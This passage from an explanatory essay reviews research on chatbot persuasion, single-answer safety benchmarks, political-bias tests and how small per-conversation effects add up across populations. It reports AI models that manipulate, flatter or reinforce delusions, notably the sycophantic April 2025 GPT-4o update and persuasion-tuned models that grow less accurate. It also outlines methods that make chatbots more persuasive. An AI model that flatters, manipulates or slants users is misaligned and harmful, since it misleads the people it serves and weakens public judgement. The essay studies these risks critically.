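A larger set of experiments helps to explain why manipulative tactics added so little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

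The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, raised average agreement by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale compared with people who had no such conversation. That increase could come from many people moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it does not mean that 12 per cent of people changed sides.

A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message that it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 per cent. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, which is a strong result for a nine-minute chat.

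Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for the source of the effect. Personalisation added less than half a percentage point on average, although many people worry about models using information about someone to choose arguments that will work on them. Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them added only about 1.6 points.

Training done after a model has acquired its general abilities mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This method made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

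Safety frameworks concentrate on the most capable new models, but a routine update to an existing chatbot could make it more persuasive than a much larger successor. OpenAI's current framework does not require anyone to check for this. A campaign could also build a persuasive chatbot without using a leading developer's product, which supports OpenAI's view that no company can solve the problem alone.

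The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told models to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective, and the moral appeals did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions.

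The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the instructions and training methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. The inaccurate claims may not be what persuaded people, since a model that makes more claims can persuade people with the accurate ones and still make more mistakes. Even so, a company or campaign that trained a chatbot to be persuasive could make it less truthful without telling it to lie.

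Little of this would fall under Google's list of eight tactics. Giving someone many relevant facts counts as rational persuasion if the facts are true. If some are false or one-sided, the chatbot may be manipulating people under Google's definition, which includes misrepresenting information, even if it uses none of the listed tactics. A developer that counted only those tactics would miss what seems to be a chatbot's most effective way to change someone's mind.

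### Chatbots against expert persuaders

OpenAI's 2023 scale compared models with human persuaders. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have since made a similar comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI competed with people to change participants' views on British policy questions.

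The researchers sought out strong human opponents. Besides ordinary recruits, they used roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000.

Ordinary recruits moved opinion 4.7 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, the tournament's best performers 7.2 points more, the debaters 8.3 and the AI systems about 13. Among participants who had started out opposed, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

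The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to human length and speed. In the first round, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had started almost instantly and produced 294 words. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say, which fits the earlier finding about facts. This suggests that, as a simple safeguard, a developer could make a chatbot less persuasive by shortening its answers on political questions.

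AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Few people would call that a harm, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them. Because the same ability can serve good and bad ends, a high score for persuasion does not by itself show that a model is dangerous.

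OpenAI's old scale would have been hard to apply to these results. "Medium" included being as persuasive as a conversation with a typical person chosen at random. The ordinary recruits closely match that description, and the AI systems beat them by 8.2 points. "High" meant matching a country-wide change agent, which no experiment of this kind can show. Current models probably fall somewhere in the wide gap between the two levels. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to decide whether they were still medium, because it could release them only if they were.

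### When nobody is trying to persuade

In all of these experiments, a researcher told the AI which side to take. That is the right way to find out what a propagandist could do with a chatbot, but most people who ask a chatbot about politics use an ordinary assistant with no such instruction.

Akbulut and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary use. In one set of simulated conversations, the model's only task was to help a user reach a decision, and 1.9 per cent of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 22.3 per cent when it had a hidden goal. The low rate is reassuring about the tactics, but a second language model played the user, so the simulations could not show any effect on people's opinions. The study's human participants who did not talk to a persuasive chatbot read cards instead. In the British experiments on expert persuaders, the comparison group talked to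 ChatGPT about something other than politics.

So none of these comparisons shows what happens when people discuss a political question with an assistant that nobody has told to persuade them. The slanted answer on nuclear power is one such case. It uses none of the eight tactics, so a test of propensity would not detect it. A test of efficacy would measure how well the model argued for the side the researchers had chosen, not which side it favours when none is assigned.

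In a single conversation, an unintended slant probably has a much smaller effect than a deliberate attempt to persuade. If a model that packs its replies with evidence for one side moves opinion by 10 or 13 points, an answer that gives one side slightly more space should move it by far less. The experiments therefore provide a rough upper limit for the effect of one conversation, but not for the effect of consulting the same assistant for years, because most participants had only one or a few conversations.

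Users may not notice when a chatbot is slanted. In Google's policy experiments, participants rated whether the chatbot had given them a "balanced and objective perspective" on a scale from 1 to 5. The chatbot secretly instructed to win them over to one side scored 3.7 on average. If people tend to see a deliberately one-sided chatbot as fairly balanced, a developer cannot rely on complaints to reveal a much weaker slant.

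Researchers could fill part of this gap by slightly changing the existing design. They could randomly assign people to discuss either nuclear power or another topic with the ordinary product, under its normal settings, and then compare the two groups' opinions on nuclear power. Neither Google's manipulation threshold nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires such a test.

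## Why safety tests examine one conversation at a time

Google recruited more than 10,000 people for its manipulation experiments, but most safety tests involve no users. A program sends the model a list of prompts, and a grader scores the responses.

### How a standard evaluation works

A developer chooses a harm to look for, such as encouraging self-harm, and collects prompts that might lead the model to cause it. The model answers each prompt, and a grader, often another language model but sometimes a person with a marking scheme, decides whether each answer is acceptable. The share of unacceptable answers is the failure rate. Before a release, the developer compares that rate with an earlier model's or with a limit it has set.

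*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives some typical results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. On AIR 2024, a benchmark (a published set of test prompts with a scoring rule), the model refused 97.8 per cent of prompts about self-harm and 80.6 per cent of those about violence and extremism. The rest counted as failures. These figures make it easy to compare two models, but they don't measure how many people ask such questions or what happens to someone who gets a bad answer.

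The same review covers 210 safety benchmarks. In 166 of them, a pass-or-fail rate is the main or only measure, and just 36 distinguish between more and less serious harm. The designers of 170 had defined the risk in advance and knew what would trigger it, and only two benchmarks were designed to find dangers nobody had foreseen.

A bad result does not always stop a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested models that spring. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, but it used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block launches. Experts also spent time talking to each new model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to the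 new and old versions.

### Three levels of testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts safety tests into three levels. Capability tests examine the model and its output, human interaction tests examine what happens to the people who use the model, and systemic impact tests examine the effects on society, the economy or the environment.

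They illustrate the levels with misinformation. A capability test can show that a model makes false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on the reader and on how the product presents them, so measuring belief requires a test with people. Any damage to public knowledge also depends on wider conditions, such as whether a country has institutions that check facts. For the slanted answer on nuclear power, the corresponding measurements would be the number of words given to each side, the change in a reader's opinion and the change in the national debate.

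Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected the tests they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most were tests of capability, and the other two kinds were rare. That count is now three years old, and they did not claim it was complete. The more recent review of 210 benchmarks sorts them by how well their designers understood the risk, so it cannot show whether the balance has changed. Research on human interaction has clearly grown, as the large experiments on persuasion show.

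Systemic impact is harder to test because societies are complicated and some effects appear only when a great many people use a product. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that an effect may be too small to detect in individual interactions and noticeable only across the whole system.

### Tests over many turns

Long conversations fall between single answers and society as a whole in scale. Researchers can test them without recruiting anybody by having a second language model play the user. Each message and its reply make up a turn.

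Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each between simulated users and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. The simulated users believed in a conspiracy, showed signs of psychosis or mania, or were absorbed in a pseudo-scientific theory. Two research assistants graded every reply for eight behaviours, including flattery, pushing back and referring the user to outside help.

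In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often over the whole conversation. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. A test that reported only the total would have rated the models about the same, although GPT-5's pattern is surely better for someone whose delusion is getting worse.

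*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its safeguards became less effective as conversations went on, and that Anthropic has acknowledged similar difficulties. It also cites an assessment by Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation, in which chatbots responded better to explicit statements of crisis than to warning signs scattered through a long conversation.

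*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger simulation, based on 18 real cases in which a chatbot had reportedly contributed to severe psychological harm. The researchers turned these cases into 2,160 scenarios by varying the user's age, sex, income and circumstances, then ran every scenario with four models, producing 157,054 turns. A grading model classified about 37 per cent of the replies it assessed as making further harm more likely and 53 per cent as making it less likely.

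Every scenario came from a case that had ended badly, so the 37 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary use. The researchers also designed the user's messages so that his symptoms worsened in stages. The test therefore measures how a chatbot responds to someone who is deteriorating, and cannot establish whether the chatbot caused the deterioration. The chatbots had access to the whole conversation, but the grader received only the scenario and a single reply, so even this test scored replies one at a time.

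Simulated users can also behave in ways that real people would not. In one conversation that Kirgis and colleagues ran, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then kept sending messages from an ambulance and later from the hospital. GPT-5 responded positively throughout.

Tests over many turns can still find faults that tests of single answers miss, such as a safeguard that wears off. They would be less useful for detecting the slanted answer, because the slant is there from the first reply. Saltz and Leibowicz list larger units that a developer could examine, including several sessions with the same user or everything on one account. But an account usually belongs to one person, and the slant matters because so many people receive it.

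### Why developers test this way

The best reason for testing single answers is probably that they can be tested quickly. A developer needs results before release, and Vaccaro, Song and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that a large study with people can take months, while models change from week to week. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Effects on society are also hard to measure before release, because a model that nobody has used yet cannot have changed public opinion.

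However, this is a reason to measure those effects after release, not to leave them unmeasured. Some trials with people are also still possible, since Google reported some in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a compromise for testing how much a model helps people do harm. Developers could use past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to results with people, then predict the results for each new version and run a new trial when the prediction looks worrying.

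Developers also need tests they can repeat. If the old model and the new one answer the same prompts, a difference in their scores should reflect a difference between the models. Conversations with real people never go the same way twice. This is another good reason to use fixed prompts, although they are less repeatable than they seem. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked an OpenAI model each multiple-choice question three times. The model changed its answer at least once on 6 to 21 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark and settings.

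A failed answer also gives engineers something to correct. If a survey showed that the public had turned against nuclear power, engineers could not tell from it which of several billion answers was responsible, or whether any of them was. But this only shows that single answers help engineers find the cause of a problem the company already knows about.

Privacy is a strong objection to some of the alternatives. To follow people across sessions, a company has to store and examine conversations in which they may have discussed their health or thoughts of suicide. The objection is weak when the users are simulated or the people studied are volunteers. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a workshop where participants suggested that a trusted third party could hold sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers.

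The last reason is how companies train their models. OpenAI explains that in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the system rates each response, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The ratings reflect whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. This helps explain why companies also test models one response at a time, but it does little to justify the practice, because tests that judge responses the same way are likely to miss whatever the training missed.

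### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also seemed to worsen sycophancy in some cases.

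The automated tests generally looked good before the launch, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk internally and was researching related problems, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. It weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and decided to launch.

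The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts. OpenAI came to a similar view and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results were good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the experts' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

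Tests of single answers could have caught this, because flattery is visible in a single answer. A few hundred prompts designed to invite flattery would probably have exposed the change, but OpenAI did not test for it. The A/B test is more instructive, because it involved real people using the real product and still gave the wrong result. It measured whether they liked the responses, and people often like flattery, so adding more users would not have helped.

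The length of the test also mattered. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A compliment that pleases someone on Monday might leave them overconfident by the end of the month. Researchers have since run trials on how sycophantic chatbots affect people.

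In tests in October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o in ChatGPT showed three times as much harmful behaviour as the newer GPT-5, after adjusting for severity. But GPT-5 still flattered the simulated user almost once per turn.

OpenAI was lucky that this fault was easy to see. Users noticed the flattery and complained within days. They would be much less likely to complain about a slight bias for or against nuclear power.

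### What the tests leave out

In several recent studies, changing one condition of a standard test to bring it closer to real use also changed the results.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested whether safety ratings change when the grader knows who is asking. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money. Another model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with a profile of the user. When the profile described a highly vulnerable person, such as someone isolated, ill and in debt, the typical rating for the same answers fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe).

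The researchers tested whether vulnerable people would get better advice if they mentioned their circumstances. Adding up to five personal details to the prompts did not close the gap, whether the details were those that users said they would be most likely to mention or those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. The exact scores depend on the grading model and its instructions, which the researchers did not formally check against human judgements. But the direction was the same for all three models and both subjects, and a grader that has no information about the user can hardly account for a danger that depends on who the user is.

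Most researchers test models through the API, the connection that other software uses to send prompts to a model, because they can automate it, while most of the public uses the ChatGPT app. Kirgis and colleagues compared the two and found that GPT-4o behaved badly almost twice as much through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller, and ChatGPT was slightly worse. Because the difference varies by model, researchers cannot correct their API results by a fixed amount.

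They also compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with those from a similar test that August. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same. Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Even so, a reversal this large is a reason not to rely on a safety score that is a few months old.

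Encarnación and colleagues made a larger comparison that also covered web search. They asked 401 questions of GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for logged-out ChatGPT users. The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | API, no search | ChatGPT, no search | API with search | ChatGPT with search |
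|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9 | 79.1 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| SafetyBench | 88.5 | 85.9 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

Searching the web made the model less accurate in every case. On SafetyBench, it also changed which version did better. Most of the gaps between ChatGPT and the API are only two or three points, and on BBQ they could be due to chance.

The sources differed far more than the scores. When both versions searched the web for the same question, only about 4 per cent of the pages they cited were the same. If a model relies on what it finds online to answer a question about nuclear power, its answer may lean to one side because of the pages it chooses. A test with search switched off would not detect that, and an API test might not detect the lean that people see in the app.

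### Testing for political bias

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test for political bias. Political bias is mostly a concern about society, but both tests score a chatbot's answers.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT have no political bias in any direction. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*, the test uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics and measures five kinds of bias. The models were nearly objective on neutral prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. GPT-5 showed 30 per cent less bias than earlier models.

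Anthropic has reported assessments of political bias for each of its models since February 2025. It gives the model pairs of prompts that approach a subject from opposite political sides. A grader compares the two answers to check whether the model treats both sides equally well, whether it acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses to answer. *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*, from Stephen's Lighthouse, reports that the test has 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics.

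Pairing opposite requests is a good way to detect a slant. An essay in favour of nuclear power may look good until a grader sees that the essay against it is longer and better argued. But the user in the running example asks a neutral question, which has no opposite to pair it with. The test would detect the slant only if it also appeared when people asked for one side of the argument. Plushcap, which summarises technical posts, adds that Anthropic's test concentrates on American politics and single exchanges.

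The grader's judgement is another difficulty. Anthropic used one of its Claude models as the main grader, then checked a sample of 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders' results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias and "no consensus on how to measure it", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

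Researchers can instead ask the public whether a model's answers seem slanted. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Asking the public is useful because a company could otherwise satisfy its own grader while half the country disagreed. But the perception of a slant doesn't show that it influenced anyone, and people who notice a slant may well discount it.

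OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. This is more informative than a test score because it concerns actual use, but the total presumably includes many responses about recipes, homework and computer code, which lower the percentage. Even a small percentage can represent many responses. If each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users received ten responses a week, 0.01 per cent would be 800,000 responses a week. The estimate would also miss any slant too slight for the grader to detect, however many people received it.

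### When a failure rate is enough

Defenders of single-answer tests can reply that the size of the audience is easy to take into account. If a chatbot leaves out a dangerous drug interaction in one answer out of 100,000, and people ask 50 million such questions in a year, it will give 500 dangerous answers. The company can calculate this from an accurate failure rate and a count of the questions, without studying society.

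Yu and colleagues propose a calculation of this kind. For each subject, they multiply the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by the subject's share of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table shows the results of applying their formula to the refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku. The results in the last two rows differ from the published ones, which do not follow from the paper's own figures.

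| Subject | Prompts refused | Share of real use | Expected failures per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The refusal rates are fairly similar, but the expected number of failures for sexual content is about 800 times the number for self-harm, so refusal rates alone would give a developer a poor idea of how often each kind of failure occurs. The estimates are rough, since real questions about violence are probably milder than benchmark prompts. The estimates also do not account for severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than many about sex.

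For harms like these, the defenders are largely right. The method works if the fault is visible in the answer, the test prompts resemble real questions, and each failure does its damage separately. The missed drug interaction meets the first and last conditions, and a developer can meet the second by choosing its prompts carefully. A company with a billion users could learn a good deal by publishing such estimates beside its failure rates.

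With an ordinary grader, the slanted answer fails the first condition because its failure rate is zero, and multiplying that by a billion still gives zero. If a stricter grader caught the slant, the multiplication would give only the number of slanted answers. To learn what effect those answers had, researchers would need to measure their average effect on readers. They could then multiply that average by the number of readers only if the effects simply added up, which they may not do when readers also talk to one another.

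## How small effects in single conversations add up across a population

The simplest way to estimate a product's aggregate effect, the total change its use causes across a population, is to multiply its failure rate by the number of conversations. This leaves out conversations that are acceptable individually. They can also have a large aggregate effect if they all move opinion slightly in one direction, if many people rely on one source for their judgements, or if they generate more text than an institution can read.

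### Rare failures

As with the missed drug interaction, the expected number of failures is N × p, where N is the number of conversations and p is the failure rate. At a hypothetical rate of one in 10,000, we would expect 100,000 failures in a billion conversations. If the failures are independent, the actual total will almost always be within 1,000 of that figure, so a company that knows the rate can predict the total closely.

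Low failure rates are hard to measure. If a model fails about once in 10,000 prompts, a test with 1,000 representative prompts has a 90 per cent chance of producing no failures, and the developer would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A model can therefore pass a properly run test and still fail 100,000 times in use.

### A small shift in the average

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave the classic account of how a small change in everyone can matter more than a large change in a few. His paper *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) distinguished the causes of individual cases from the causes of a disease's frequency. Blood pressure varied among London civil servants and among Kenyan nomads, perhaps for much the same reasons in both groups. But high blood pressure was common among the civil servants and absent among the nomads because the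 whole London distribution was higher. Comparing civil servants only with each other could not explain that difference.

Rose also pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In the figures he used, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, at 0.7 per 1,000 births. Because they had 78 per cent of all babies, they had 51 per cent of those with the syndrome. Mothers of 40 and over, whose risk was far higher, had 13 per cent.

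The same reasoning applies to opinions. Suppose opposition to nuclear power follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a slanted chatbot raises everyone's opposition by d standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread. The share of people more than c standard deviations above the old average then rises from 1 − Φ(c) to 1 − Φ(c − d), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. The table shows the results for an invented shift of 0.1 standard deviations.

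| Position of the line | Share beyond it before | Share beyond it after | Extra people per million | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the average | 50.00% | 53.98% | 39,800 | 8% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 15.87% | 18.41% | 25,400 | 16% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.28% | 2.87% | 6,000 | 26% |
| 3 standard deviations above | 0.13% | 0.19% | 500 | 38% |

If everyone moved 2.5 points against nuclear power on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, each person would have moved much less than participants did in the experiments on deliberate persuasion. But if people at least two standard deviations above the original average are angry enough to join a campaign against nuclear power, this small shift would give the campaign about a quarter more potential members.

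The relative increase is largest at the extremes, but far more people cross a threshold near the middle. If a country were evenly split before a referendum on nuclear power, the same shift would produce a result of 54 to 46. The effect near the middle is probably more important for the slanted answer.

The formula assumes that the whole curve moves without changing shape, an assumption that has some support in medicine. *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve* (Penman and Johnson, 2006) reports that Rose and his colleagues studied 52 centres in 32 countries and found strong correlations between a population's average for a risk factor and the share of people with extreme values. But Penman and Johnson doubt that shifting the whole population is the best way to prevent adult obesity.

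How a shift is distributed across people matters just as much for opinions. An average shift of 0.1 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by that amount, or that one person in ten moved by a full standard deviation and the rest did not move. If those who moved were a random tenth of the population, the share beyond two standard deviations would rise to 3.63 per cent, compared with 2.87 per cent if everyone had moved equally. If they had all started near the middle, the share would not rise at all. Researchers therefore need to know who moved as well as the average shift.

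Rose warned that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing one person with another would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because people would differ only in their susceptibility. Similarly, if everyone in a country used the same assistant with the same slant, researchers could not find the slant's effect by comparing people within the country. They would need to compare the country with another country, or with its own past.

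### Judgements that share a source

Many people together usually judge a question better than one person alone, because their mistakes partly cancel out. Their mistakes cancel out less if everyone has consulted the same chatbot.

Suppose n people each estimate something, such as the cost of a new reactor, and their errors have variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation). If the errors are independent, the average estimate has an error variance of σ²/n, so a bigger group does better. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the error variance of the average is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). A group of m independent people would do equally well if m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r), because their error variance, σ²/m, would be the same.

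With invented values of n = 1,000 and r = 0.1, the thousand estimates carry about as much information as ten independent ones. Adding more people hardly helps, because a group of any size provides no more information than 1/r independent people, which is ten in this example.

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) connects this problem to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Condorcet considered a jury voting on a question with a right answer. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors decide independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. If each juror is right 55 per cent of the time, for example, a majority of 11 jurors would be right 63 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. The formula for correlated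 estimates applies to averages rather than votes, but it suggests that 1,001 jurors with a correlation of 0.1 would do about as well as 11 independent ones.

A chatbot can make each person's judgement more accurate while making a group's majority decision less accurate. Suppose 1,001 jurors, each right 55 per cent of the time, judge independently and decide by majority vote. If they all instead consult a model that is right 80 per cent of the time and vote as it suggests, each juror's accuracy rises from 55 to 80 per cent, and the model would look successful in a test of individual answers. However, the majority's accuracy falls from 99.9 to 80 per cent, because the jurors are now all wrong on the same occasions.

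That comparison overstates how well the jury would do without the chatbot, because real voters have never been independent. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that shared evidence and news coverage have always correlated people's opinions. If the jurors' opinions had started with a correlation of 0.1, and a majority had been right about 63 per cent of the time, copying the model would have improved the group's judgement too. Whether the chatbot does damage therefore depends on how independent people's opinions were before they used it.

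Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that assistants correlate people's opinions more than newspapers do, because people use them all day for work, personal decisions and casual questions. A newspaper's competitors can also publicly correct its false claims, but nobody else sees what a chatbot told one user in private.

They also suggest that an assistant that remembers its users might reinforce what each of them already believes, which would divide the public instead of making it more uniform. They think it is hard to predict which tendency will prevail, and that both could occur together if a model has moderate views by default but defers to users with strong ones. Using the formula requires a value for r, and their argument does not establish even whether chatbots are raising or lowering it.

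### More than an institution can read

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency has enough staff to read 10,000 public comments on a plan for nuclear power stations. It normally receives 8,000 and reads them all. This time, campaigners use a chatbot to write another 992,000, each polite, relevant and different from the rest, so the agency receives a million comments that all comply with the rules.

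In this example, the agency can read only 1 per cent of the comments. If it chooses them at random, it would read about 80 of the 8,000 that citizens wrote themselves. Unlike a shift in opinion, this harm begins only when there are more comments than the agency can read. Another 2,000 comments would have done no damage, because the agency had time to read them.

A filter that removed 99 per cent of the campaigners' comments and mistakenly removed 5 per cent of the others would still leave 17,520 comments, which is too many, and would discard those of 400 citizens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect overloaded agencies to introduce complicated forms or paid priority channels, which favour people with more resources. Each campaign also has a reason to send more comments to get noticed, but when they all do so, the channel becomes slower for everyone.

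Institutions can suffer this kind of overload without AI. After the 2020 American election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and places such as Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding the documents. A chatbot removes most of the effort that used to limit such campaigns. But chatbots also help people who would otherwise struggle to write a comment, so an agency cannot simply reject every comment written with one.

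### Repeated use by one person

These formulas mostly treat conversations as separate events, but a regular user carries the effects of one conversation into the next. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps offering them, until the user finds it harder to consider others.

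The order and repetition of the replies matter, so counting them would not capture this process. A claim may seem more credible the second time a user sees it, and a request may become more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant. Li and colleagues present the example as a possibility to investigate and draw their evidence mainly from social media.

Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* describes the case of Molly Russell, a London schoolgirl who died in 2017 at the age of 14 after seeing large amounts of material about depression and self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest. In 2022, a coroner ruled that the material had contributed to her death and found that the platforms' algorithms had promoted harmful content she had not requested. The case shows that a sequence of recommendations can contribute to serious harm, but it involved social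 media rather than a chatbot, and some of the content was harmful in itself.

### Safe models and damaged institutions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues combine several of these effects into a broader argument about sociopolitical risk, which they define as a threat to a society's ability to work out what it wants and achieve it through accountable institutions. They consider a million submissions that paralyse an agency to be a sociopolitical risk even if each one is acceptable, whereas they consider a single toxic answer to be a fault in the model.

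They treat government as a loop in which citizens send votes, comments and appeals to institutions, institutions turn these into decisions, and citizens respond. AI could damage the loop by making beliefs more uniform or more rigid, or by producing submissions and political content faster than anyone can check them. It could also make official decisions impossible to audit and leave governments dependent on a few developers who decide how their models treat sensitive subjects. They argue that all this could happen even if every model did exactly what its operator intended. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, makes the same central claim.

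AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* had argued that few safety questions can be answered by looking at a model alone, partly because a malicious user can hide the purpose of a request. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues go further, because their argument applies even when no user is malicious.

Their evidence is weaker on that point. One of their main examples is a set of automated calls in January 2024 that used AI to imitate President Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire voters to save their vote for November. The calls reached an estimated 25,000 people, but they were forgeries that any competent safety test would reject. The records requests in Maricopa County were acceptable one by one, but they did not depend on AI. Neither example shows AI causing trouble through individually acceptable requests. That is still a prediction, though a fairly modest one, because they also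 cite studies in which language models could write enough submissions to overwhelm a public comment system.

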